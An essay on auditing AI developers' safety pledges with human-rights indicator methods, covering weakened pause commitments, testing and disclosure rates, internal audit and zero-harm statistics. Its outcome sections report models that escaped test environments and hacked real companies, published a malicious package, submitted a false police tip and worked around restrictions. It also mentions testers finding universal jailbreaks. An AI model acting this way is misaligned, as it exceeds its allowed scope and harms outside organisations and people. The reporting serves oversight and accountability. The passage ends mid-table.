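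Later studies looked more closely at when commitments work. Eric Neumayer found in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005) that ratification was more beneficial in more democratic countries and in those with stronger civil society. In highly autocratic countries with little civil society, it had no effect or was associated with more violations. Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties matter most in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there have a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding.

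Christopher Fariss's *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) challenged the abuse data used in most of these studies, which came from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argued that both organizations had become stricter over the years, looking harder for abuse and counting more acts as abuse, so a country could improve and still receive the same score. When he corrected for this, the association between ratifying the Convention against Torture and respect for human rights became positive.

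The studies suggest that a formal commitment alone is weak evidence of later conduct, but that it is better evidence when someone can enforce it. They are observational, so they can't fully separate a treaty's effect from a government's reasons for ratifying it. Applying their findings to companies requires a further inference, and there are too few AI developers for a similar statistical study.

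The available cases at least show that developers do not always keep their commitments. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Inflection, had not published the promised framework when SaferAI made its assessment. xAI had committed to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits.

An auditor can use the research to choose which structural details to record. The closest equivalents of courts and an active civil society are provisions that let someone other than management act on a breach, such as outside audits, a board that can reverse decisions and protection for staff who report violations. Anthropic promises staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its framework, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. It also commits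 to a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures. These provisions are also promises, but they make it more likely that somebody will notice if the company breaks its other commitments.

### Pledges that the author can rewrite

Safety frameworks are weaker evidence than treaties in one respect, because a developer can change its framework whenever it likes. A government cannot rewrite a treaty by itself, although it can attach reservations when it joins and can leave some treaties. If an auditor looks only at the current version of a framework, a developer that has deleted a promise appears to be keeping all its promises.

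The clearest examples concern pauses, the promises to stop developing or releasing a model that is too dangerous. Four leading developers have changed theirs.

| Developer | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: will pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: will delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
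| OpenAI | December 2023: may deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | April 2025: will halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a rival does less |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: would put deployment or development on hold if safeguards were not ready | 2025: a response plan "may involve" a hold (version 2), then no explicit promise of one (version 3) |
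| Meta | 2025: will stop development at the critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk, and will not release a model at the high threshold | April 2026: will develop or deploy "with mitigations" |

The developers changed their commitments in different ways. Anthropic replaced a duty to pause with one that depends on its position in the AI race. As recently as May 2025, it had committed to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. Google DeepMind weakened its promise in stages, from "would" to "may" and then to no explicit commitment. Meta changed the prescribed response at both thresholds, but in the same revision extended its framework to cover the loss of human control over AI.

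OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because its earlier sentence is about deployment and its later one is about development. The 2025 framework still bars the deployment of a model with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI weakened its policy more clearly by adding a clause on competitors and by replacing a fixed risk score with a judgement about what is sufficient.

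Experts can also disagree about whether a promise has disappeared. According to the index, version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework contains no commitment to pause, but METR counts it among the policies with conditions for halting development. The passage METR quotes gives examples of when the company would consider the risk acceptable for further development or deployment. A reader can infer that development should otherwise stop, but Google DeepMind does not say so.

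The companies' reasons mostly concern what other developers do. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that it could be counterproductive for one company to take strict measures regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's clause lets it take account of the risk that other companies' models already create. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies did the same.

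This argument is a serious one, because if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the danger may hardly fall, and the careful developer loses its influence over how the technology develops. But every company can make the same argument about its competitors. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also warned that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

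By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed keeping open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All these statements assumed that well-resourced companies in several countries would stop together, under terms each could verify, and no company promised to go first. A coordinated pause might well be safer than a unilateral one, but if a pledge depends on a future agreement, an auditor has nothing to check until that agreement exists.

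### A version-history indicator

The remedy is a structural indicator that covers all the versions of a policy together. For each change to a commitment, the auditor would record:

- the old and new wording, side by side
- whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, or whether readers disagree
- the date on which the company published the change and the date on which it took effect
- the reason the company gave for that particular change
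- who approved it, and whether anyone outside the company reviewed it first
- whether any of the company's models was close to the threshold concerned

The notice period is the number of days from publication to the date of effect. The auditor can use these entries to report how many commitments a developer has weakened, how many of those changes came with a specific reason, and how much notice the developer gave. The auditor should count strengthened commitments separately. In a combined count, Meta's new provisions on loss of control could offset the weaker response at its critical threshold, although the two changes are largely unrelated.

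Comparing the wording directly also prevents mistakes. The index describes the promise of a roughly annual outside review in Anthropic's 2026 framework as an improvement on earlier commitments. But SaferAI quotes the same promise, also limited to procedural matters, from the May 2025 version, so an auditor who had both texts would record no change.

The last item on the list matters because a company has most reason to weaken a rule when the rule is about to apply. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 that July, and the model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. xAI did not strictly break a promise, since the earlier version was only a draft, and the sequence does not prove why it made the change. A reader of the final version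 would still want to know about it.

Some of this information is becoming compulsory. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to keep a changelog that describes how and why they updated their framework, with a version number and date. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and justify any material modification within 30 days. Similar rules take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

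However, the state laws don't require advance notice. A company could change its framework on the first of the month and tell the public on the thirtieth, a notice period of minus 29 days. California can also fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to remove promises they might break. A version history would at least show these removals.

Human rights law already covers this situation by requiring states to justify any deliberate backward step. Under General comment No. 3 of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a state must justify the step by reference to all the rights in the Covenant and to the full use of its available resources. General comment No. 14 added a strong presumption against such steps and requires the state to prove that it considered all the alternatives.

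In *General comment No. 19* (2008), on social security, the committee says it will examine whether the state had a reasonable justification, whether the people affected took part in examining the proposals, whether the measure discriminates or does lasting harm, and whether an independent national body reviewed it. After the financial crisis, the committee's chair told states in a 2012 letter that austerity measures should be temporary, necessary and proportionate.

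The rule suits AI pledges because it lets a developer weaken a commitment but requires it to explain why. A ban on weakening would be a mistake, since some early thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen, and companies that could never relax a promise would probably make fewer. Under the committee's approach, Anthropic's public argument about competitors would count as a justification, and the auditor would then examine the alternatives. For example, Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and suspended it only when a named rival released a comparably dangerous model. It could also have made the change temporary by stating the conditions that would restore the old promise.

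The companies' main excuse for not pausing is that their rivals would not pause either. A developer that gives this reason is able to pause but believes that pausing would achieve little. In the committee's terms, it is unwilling rather than unable, although its reason may be a good one. The auditor should therefore record the change as a weakening with a stated reason and ask for evidence: which competitor the company has in mind, what that competitor has released, and why a pause would not reduce the risk.

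The main difference is who judges the justification. A state has to defend a backward step before the committee, which can publicly reject its reasons. The American state laws require a developer to publish a justification, but no one has to accept it before the change takes effect. Until an outside body has the power to judge these justifications, the auditor can record that a company gave a reason and assess whether it is specific and supported by evidence, but has no authority to reject the change.

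## Writing process indicators from a developer's conduct

Process indicators cover what a developer does under its safety framework, such as whether it finishes the tests it promised, fixes the problems they reveal and answers employees who object. They help an auditor notice when a developer ignores its framework, which can happen even if the framework is strict and has stayed unchanged for years.

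### Links, effort and money

OHCHR requires a process indicator to link a structural indicator to an outcome and to show explicitly how much effort the duty-bearer is making.

Some familiar statistics pass the effort test only after they are reworded. The share of people with decent sanitation describes a country's condition, which may owe little to its present government. OHCHR instead uses the share who received access to improved sanitation during the reporting period. Similarly, the share of a developer's models that refuse to help with cyberattacks describes the models, so an indicator of the company's conduct would instead be the share that it retrained or restricted after a test exposed a weakness.

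OHCHR often pairs one process indicator with another. For labour standards, it pairs the share of businesses that officials inspected with the share of inspections that led to administrative action or prosecution. Without the second figure, a government could get full credit for inspections that had no consequences. An auditor of AI pledges similarly needs one indicator for the tests a developer ran and another for what it did when a result crossed a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so xAI could do well on the first indicator even if its test results changed nothing.

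A reviewer can measure the effort behind a vaccination programme by its budget or by the share of children it reaches. Both are process indicators, but OHCHR prefers the second because results depend on institutions and other local conditions as well as spending, so one region may spend less per person than another in the same country and achieve more.

A developer's safety budget has the same weakness, and the developer also decides which of its spending counts as safety. Budgets are still worth collecting, but only to help check a developer's claim that it lacked the means to test a model properly.

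### Five indicators for a developer

An auditor could use the following indicators for five promises common in AI pledges. Each indicator is a percentage, so it needs a numerator, a denominator and a time period.

| Promise | Numerator | Denominator | Period and unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Releases for which the developer finished all required tests before launch, on the version it launched | All releases that the safety framework covers | Year; % of releases |
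| Access for outside testers | Releases that an independent group tested before launch and could report on freely | The same releases | Year; % of releases |
| Security of model weights | Accounts whose access to the weights the security team reviewed and then confirmed or removed | All accounts, human or automated, that could read the weights during the quarter | Quarter; % of accounts |
| Handling of internal incidents | Incidents for which the company found a cause and completed a fix by its own deadline | All incidents and near misses with a deadline in the quarter | Quarter; % of incidents |
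| Staff concerns | Concerns that someone outside the employee's management line investigated and answered by the deadline | All safety concerns, raised through any channel, with a deadline in the year | Year; % of concerns |

The testing indicator specifies the version because a developer may keep changing a model after testing begins. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of its index, notes whether the final round of tests used the version the company released. The testing indicator covers only tests before launch. METR found that safety frameworks commonly also commit developers to testing during training and after deployment, and those commitments need their own indicators.

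A developer can also finish a test without publishing the result. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published one. If the statement was accurate, Google had kept a promise to test but was late on a promise to report. An outside auditor could confirm only the delay, and should record the testing indicator as unknown.

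The percentage for outside testers should come with a note on how much access they had. A group that spends two days with the public version of a model will probably find less than one that can examine its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

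The incident indicator measures how a company responds, because the number of incidents alone is hard to interpret. Thirteen technology companies pointed out in the Tech KPI Working Group's *Developing Key Performance Indicators for Human Rights Programs in the Technology Sector* (2026) that a well-run company can still have incidents because of a rogue employee or events outside its control. If managers' pay depends on a low count, employees also have a reason to keep quiet about problems. The auditor should report the count next to the percentage, as OHCHR does when it pairs the number of complaints received with the proportion redressed.

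A good policy for handling staff concerns isn't enough by itself. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. If nobody at a company raises a concern, the percentage can't be calculated because the denominator is zero. The auditor should say so instead of recording a perfect score, since the employees may be satisfied or may be afraid to speak up.

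### What counts as a release

The denominator can affect a result as much as the developer's conduct does. Suppose that in one year a developer launches four major models, makes six minor updates and deploys five models internally. It finishes the required tests in time for all four major models, three of the updates and one of the internal deployments.

| What the auditor counts | Tested in time | Total | Result |
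|---|---|---|---|
| Major models | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Major models and minor updates | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| Major models, minor updates and internal deployments | 8 | 15 | 53% |

All three results are arithmetically correct, and a company that chooses its own denominator will prefer the first. Developers already make such choices. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

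Updates are difficult to classify because a company can improve a system greatly without renaming it. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In early 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) reports that Google first said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model. More than doubling the score looks like a material increase whichever model was used, so the update belongs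 in the denominator.

OpenAI's "Pro" systems are harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together in March 2026, but its system card covered only the first. Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised the omission in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), then corrected their post when readers pointed out that Pro was probably the same model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI had said that tests of the earlier GPT-5 Thinking were a strong proxy for GPT-5 Pro, but it still repeated the biological tests on Pro because the model was close to a risk threshold and the extra computing power could raise its scores. Mahajan and the co-author found no public record of similar tests for GPT-5.4 Pro.

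An auditor could sort releases into three groups: those the developer tested directly, those for which it relied on tests of another model and explained why, and those with neither. Readers can then count the second group with the first or exclude it, depending on whether they accept tests of another model as a substitute.

Internal deployments are the easiest to leave out, since the public may not know they exist. Charnock and colleagues note that most writers define them as systems available only inside the company, which excludes a model that a developer sells to customers and also uses to write its training code. Their own definition covers any model that does privileged work for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. An auditor should use this broader definition, because the danger they describe, that a faulty or compromised model could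 corrupt its successors, exists whether or not customers can also use the model.

California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European code of practice asks developers to describe how they use each model in their own work. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also warns that the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so unclear that working internal systems could escape the rules entirely.

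Internal models often have no launch date, which makes "before launch" hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use begins, and an auditor could treat the start of that use as the launch. For models already in use, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting capability scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The denominator would then be the number of reports due. They also propose measuring the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, which doesn't require a launch date.

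Some exclusions are legitimate. US hospitals, for example, report the share of eligible heart-attack patients who receive each recommended treatment, and for one group of drugs they count only patients with a weakened left ventricle. This rule makes medical sense and is the same for every hospital. An auditor can likewise exclude trivial updates, such as a change to a model's menu of voices, if the rule for excluding them is set before anyone sees the results.

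A percentage is also less reliable for a developer than for a hospital, because a developer has so few releases to count. *Are AMI Patients with Comorbid Mental Illness More Likely to be Admitted*, a study that used these hospital reports, excluded hospitals with fewer than 25 eligible patients, which removed 1,547 of 4,483. No developer would come close to 25 major releases in a year. If it launched four, a single missed test would lower its result from 100 to 75 per cent. Even a perfect year is weak evidence about the next one, because a developer that skipped required tests for one release in three, at random, would still have about a one-in-five chance of testing all four. The auditor should therefore report the counts, name each release and combine several years of data before comparing companies.

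### What an internal auditor could record

Outsiders can't collect most of these numerators and denominators. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose internal audit as a way to produce them. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, and in principle can see any record and interview any employee. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the assurance AI developers now obtain extends beyond specific technical claims to how the whole company is run or whether it complies with its safety framework.

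The proposal covers three levels: the model, the technical systems around it, and the people who decide whether to release it. It lists evidence auditors would need and checks they could run on it, several of which match the indicators above.

| Indicator | What outsiders usually see | What an internal auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A system card, if the company publishes one | Whether the digital fingerprint of the tested model matches that of the released one |
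| Access for outside testers | A summary of the findings | The full reports, and whether the company fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts that exposed it |
| Security of model weights | Policies and security certificates | Access logs and the settings that control access |
| Internal incidents | Cases that the company or the press disclosed | The complete log, including near misses, and what changed after each incident |
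| Staff concerns | The whistleblowing policy and public complaints | Board and committee minutes that show whether a release went ahead despite unresolved objections |

One of their checks would make a good indicator by itself. The auditor looks for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. If there are none after several years and many releases, either the company's models never came near a threshold or the framework has little influence. The minutes and test results should help the auditor tell which.

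An auditor can judge from policies and written procedures whether a safeguard is well designed, but needs interviews, logs and incident records to learn whether it works. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known security flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in a large data breach in 2017. When a company withholds the more sensitive records, the internal auditor should state that the conclusion offers only limited assurance.

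Some evidence disappears unless someone collects it at the time. Gomez and colleagues wrote a sample audit finding in which a company, following its normal retention rules, deleted the conversations surrounding an incident before investigators could study them. An outside reviewer arriving a year later would find no recorded cause for the incident and might never learn why.

Gomez and colleagues take seriously the objection that the company would be assessing itself. They regard a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor and outside specialists for particular reviews, as the most flexible arrangement. Anthropic has done something similar by pairing an internal analysis of sabotage risks with a review by METR. For pledge audits, the internal team's most useful product would be a register of every release, incident and concern, compiled under definitions set by the outside auditor, who could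 then check a sample of entries. This arrangement is still a proposal, and a company determined to mislead its own auditors could probably do so for a while.

### Whether good process predicts good outcomes

Even accurate process indicators help prevent harm only if the processes they measure work. Medicine has tested the link between processes and outcomes for longer than AI governance has existed, and with far better data.

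Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, studied heart-attack care at 962 American hospitals using data from 2002 and 2003. The process measures included giving aspirin and beta-blockers on arrival and at discharge, advising smokers to quit, and restoring blood flow quickly. The outcome was the share of patients aged 66 or older who died within 30 days, adjusted for differences in the patients' risk. Some of the measures were significantly associated with death rates, but all the measures together explained only 6.0 per cent of the variation in those rates between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24.

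Someone who knew only a hospital's process scores could say little about its death rate, but the treatments may still work. If most hospitals already give aspirin to nearly everyone who needs it, aspirin can't explain much of the difference in their death rates. Advice on smoking probably does more for a patient over the next ten years than over the next 30 days.

A British study found a much stronger association. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators* used a national heart attack register to compare patients by how much of the recommended care they received. Compared with patients who received none, the odds of dying within 30 days were 58 per cent lower for those who received a low level of this care, 85 per cent lower for an intermediate level and about 95 per cent lower for a high level.

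These figures almost certainly overstate the benefit of the care. A patient who dies within hours has little time to receive treatment, so early death may cause low attainment as well as result from it. The figures also compare patients, whereas the American study by Bradley and colleagues compared institutions. Comparing developers is closer to comparing institutions, so an auditor should expect the weaker result of the American study.

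Other research is divided. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, found 36 relevant studies. Even among studies that used the same approach, one found lower mortality in hospitals that followed recommended processes more closely, and another did not.

The evidence linking process to outcome is even weaker for AI. Doctors had clinical trials showing that aspirin helps, and researchers could count deaths across hundreds of hospitals. Nobody has run a comparable trial of pre-release testing, and there are too few developers and severe harms for a similar count, so the link rests mainly on argument. It is reasonable to think that a company that tests a model before release is more likely to notice a dangerous ability, but no one yet knows how much this lowers the risk.

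A second finding from the hospitals applies more easily to AI developers. Hospitals that scored well on one drug measure tended to score well on the others, but these scores were only weakly related to those for smoking advice and the speed of restoring blood flow. In the British data, 39 of 45 pairs of indicators were weakly correlated. An auditor should therefore not assume that a developer that tests thoroughly also protects its model weights or listens to its staff.

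Research on corporate human rights shows how easily auditors can neglect outcomes. In *Putting the "S" in ESG*, O'Connor and Labowitz (2017) classified 1,753 indicators from 12 frameworks that investors and campaigners use to judge companies' social performance. They found that 92 per cent measured a company's efforts, such as policies, audits and training, rather than the effects on people. In the six frameworks that human rights specialists had designed, the figure was 98 per cent, perhaps because these relied heavily on what companies chose to publish. By contrast, 51 per cent of Bloomberg's indicators measured effects.

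At least two people initially coded each indicator, and they disagreed considerably about its type. The team then revised the definitions, and one person recoded the whole set. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though the gap is too wide for this to matter much. The study also counts policies as "efforts", while OHCHR would call them structural. More importantly, O'Connor and Labowitz did not test whether companies with greater efforts had better effects, and they listed that connection among the assumptions that still needed examination.

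Their result is a warning about how people choose indicators, and it applies to AI. The 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments are also mostly about effort, as are the commitments. That is appropriate when a company promises to test models before release, because testing is what it promised. But if a company promises to keep risks below a threshold, even a perfect testing record is only indirect evidence that it has kept the promise.

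The Tech KPI Working Group suggests narrowing the gap by separating robustness, meaning thorough and sincere implementation, from effectiveness. For a training course, the share of staff who attended measures robustness, and their understanding of the policy afterwards measures effectiveness. An auditor could add a check of effectiveness to each process indicator. For incident handling, the company could stage a harmless incident without warning its response team and record whether the team noticed it, found the cause and fixed the problem by the deadline.

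## Writing outcome indicators from harms, incidents and tests

A developer can write a strict safety framework, follow it closely and still release a model that causes harm. Outcome indicators should show when this happens, but the most serious harms covered by AI safety commitments have not occurred, so an auditor cannot count them the way a health ministry counts deaths.

### An outcome for every attribute

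OHCHR asks for at least one outcome indicator for each attribute of a right. Without one, a reviewer could see what a government had done but not whether anyone was better off. The rule also stops good results in one area from hiding bad results in another. In her foreword to OHCHR's guide, Navi Pillay recalled that on the eve of the Arab Spring some reports still described remarkable economic and social progress in the region. At the same time, UN human rights bodies and civil society groups were reporting censorship, exclusion and a lack of independent courts.

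Child mortality fits the rule well. Everyone agrees on what a death is, and in many countries enough young children die for a trend to show. Suppose 100,000 children are born in a country each year and 40 in every 1,000 die before the age of five. That makes about 4,000 deaths, and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 125 in either direction. If a vaccination programme cut deaths by a tenth, the fall of about 400 would stand out.

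Some AI pledges, such as a promise to publish safety reports, are easy to match with an outcome. The Seoul promise to keep severe risks below set thresholds is much harder to match. Its most direct outcome indicator would be the number of catastrophes a developer's models have caused, which is zero for both careful and careless developers.

### What a clean record can prove

Statistics can show how much reassurance a count of zero provides. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of causing harm and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row cause no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

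(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in twenty. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. A developer would need three million clean trials to bring it down to one in a million.

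The same reasoning applies to time. If catastrophes arrived at random at a steady average rate, the bound after *t* years without one would be about 3 / *t* catastrophes per year. Three years without a catastrophe give a bound of about one per year. The true rate may be far lower, but three years are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one per century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

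An auditor could pool the records of several companies. If ten developers have each gone three years without a catastrophe, their combined record is 30 years, which lowers the bound to about one catastrophe per developer every ten years. However, this assumes that all ten are equally safe, which is something the auditor is supposed to check.

The other assumptions are also doubtful. A developer that runs one test 300 times learns a lot about that test but little about other situations. Models were much less capable in 2024 than in 2026, so a year without harm in 2024 is weak evidence about the risk now.

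### Harms, near misses and tests

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so an auditor can instead count the smaller harms that models have already caused, count near misses, and measure how models behave in tests. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked.

| Evidence | Validity | Speed | Attribution to one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
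| Realised harms | High for the harm counted, uncertain for rarer and graver ones | Slow, often months | Hard when users, vendors or several models contributed |
| Near misses | Good if they share a cause with the serious harm | Fast only if someone reads the logs | Usually easier, since the developer holds the records |
| Behaviour in tests | Indirect | Fast, and possible before release | Clear |

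A series of incidents in 2026 allows a comparison of all three. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

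The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and extracted data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed before the host removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

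In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Google confirmed a similar case that month. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May. According to Google, the model stopped after determining that the companies were real, and it did no damage. Meta had confirmed in August that one of its models exploited a weakness in an outside service during testing, and a spokesperson promised Fortune (2026) a "full retrospective" once the company had all the facts.

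A separate incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access.

Then, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

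### How long discovery took

Realised harms are the most convincing of the three kinds of evidence, because nobody has to argue that an intrusion into a real company matters. But it takes time to discover them.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Approximate delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first three incidents | Earliest in April | 24 July | Three months for the earliest | 30 July |
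| Claude, fourth incident | January | August | Seven months | 9 September |
| AISI's tests | Evaluation began 25 July | 28 July | Three days at most | 4 August |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Ten weeks | 9 October |

AISI detected its incident by far the fastest. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems soon after the evaluation. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look, so most of its delay came before the search began.

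Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This differs from human rights work, where a person who has been tortured knows it, even if fear keeps them from complaining. An outcome indicator based on victims' complaints would have recorded nothing for these two organisations.

Public databases of incidents are faster but less reliable. The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards. Two of its entries, both dated 6 August, apparently describe the same event at Meta. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the outside system. A third entry, *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), covers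 a study published in *Nature*. An auditor who added up entries without reading them would count the Meta event twice and treat a laboratory finding as a harm.

### What near misses add

The false police tip shows why near misses are worth recording. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up eyewitness account. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police told the Associated Press that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

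A spam filter therefore prevented any harm to the investigation, and neither Anthropic nor its model deserves credit for that. An auditor who counted only harms would miss the event. It also came to light slowly. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip in its test logs to 28 September, and the police learned of it only in the week of the October report.

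Unlike investigators in aviation or medicine, investigators of AI near misses can replay the event. In its July report, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the research model had stopped its attack. Researchers later restarted that model from several points in the record of the incident, and it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. With enough reruns of a near miss, an auditor can estimate how often each outcome occurs, which is better evidence about the model than the original outcome alone.

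The value of near misses depends on whether they have the same causes as the harm the auditor cares about. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Two years later, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its plants were safe, even though injuries from slips and falls have different causes from explosions.

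Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In the more serious incidents, models similarly turned to real targets after failing to reach the simulated ones. Minor cases of persistence are therefore plausible warnings of major ones. They would be almost no help in judging whether a spy could steal the company's model weights, so measuring weight security requires different near misses, such as attempted thefts that the company blocked.

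### Whose failure it was

An outcome can count for or against a pledge only if the developer had some responsibility for it. Several parties shared responsibility for the cybersecurity incidents. The same outside company, Irregular, built the exercises for all four of Anthropic's incidents and also ran the tests at Meta and Google. A spokesperson for Irregular, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), called the Meta case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The incidents at the three developers shared a vendor and at least part of their cause, so an auditor could mistake them for three independent failures.

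The vendor's error only partly explains the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the extent to which models behave as their developers intend). It changed its mind six weeks later. Its researchers had edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from the edited points. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

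AISI's tests support the same conclusion. The instructions in Anthropic's own exercises had not stated which systems were in scope, but AISI's instructions did identify the networks in scope, according to OpenAI, one of whose models took part in the same evaluation. Mythos 5 still went beyond those networks, which makes it harder to blame the incident on a misleading prompt.

An auditor should therefore record the contributions of the model, the test environment and the monitoring separately, and date each judgement. The developer's own explanation also needs checking. Google did not consider the Gemini case to be misalignment and may be right, but Anthropic's first explanation was also reassuring. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

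Under a pledge, the developer remains the duty-bearer even when a vendor made the mistake. The developer chose the vendor, supplied the model without its usual safeguards and could have checked the connection. Anthropic took this view when it said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. The auditor can still mark incidents that share a vendor, so readers don't mistake one cause for several.

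Attribution will be harder outside testing, where the developer may not hold the records. Someone planning an attack may consult several models, including open-weight ones run on private computers, as well as ordinary websites. Investigators might establish that a model contributed but be unable to tell whether the attack would have happened anyway. The auditor could then report that the developer's model contributed and how strong the evidence is, without apportioning blame.

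### What a test rate measures

Tests avoid most of these problems, because the developer or outside group running them knows which model it is testing and can repeat the test as often as it likes. After its July report, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and used it to measure how often different models would take a severely harmful action.

| Model | Share of runs with a severely harmful action |
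|---|---|
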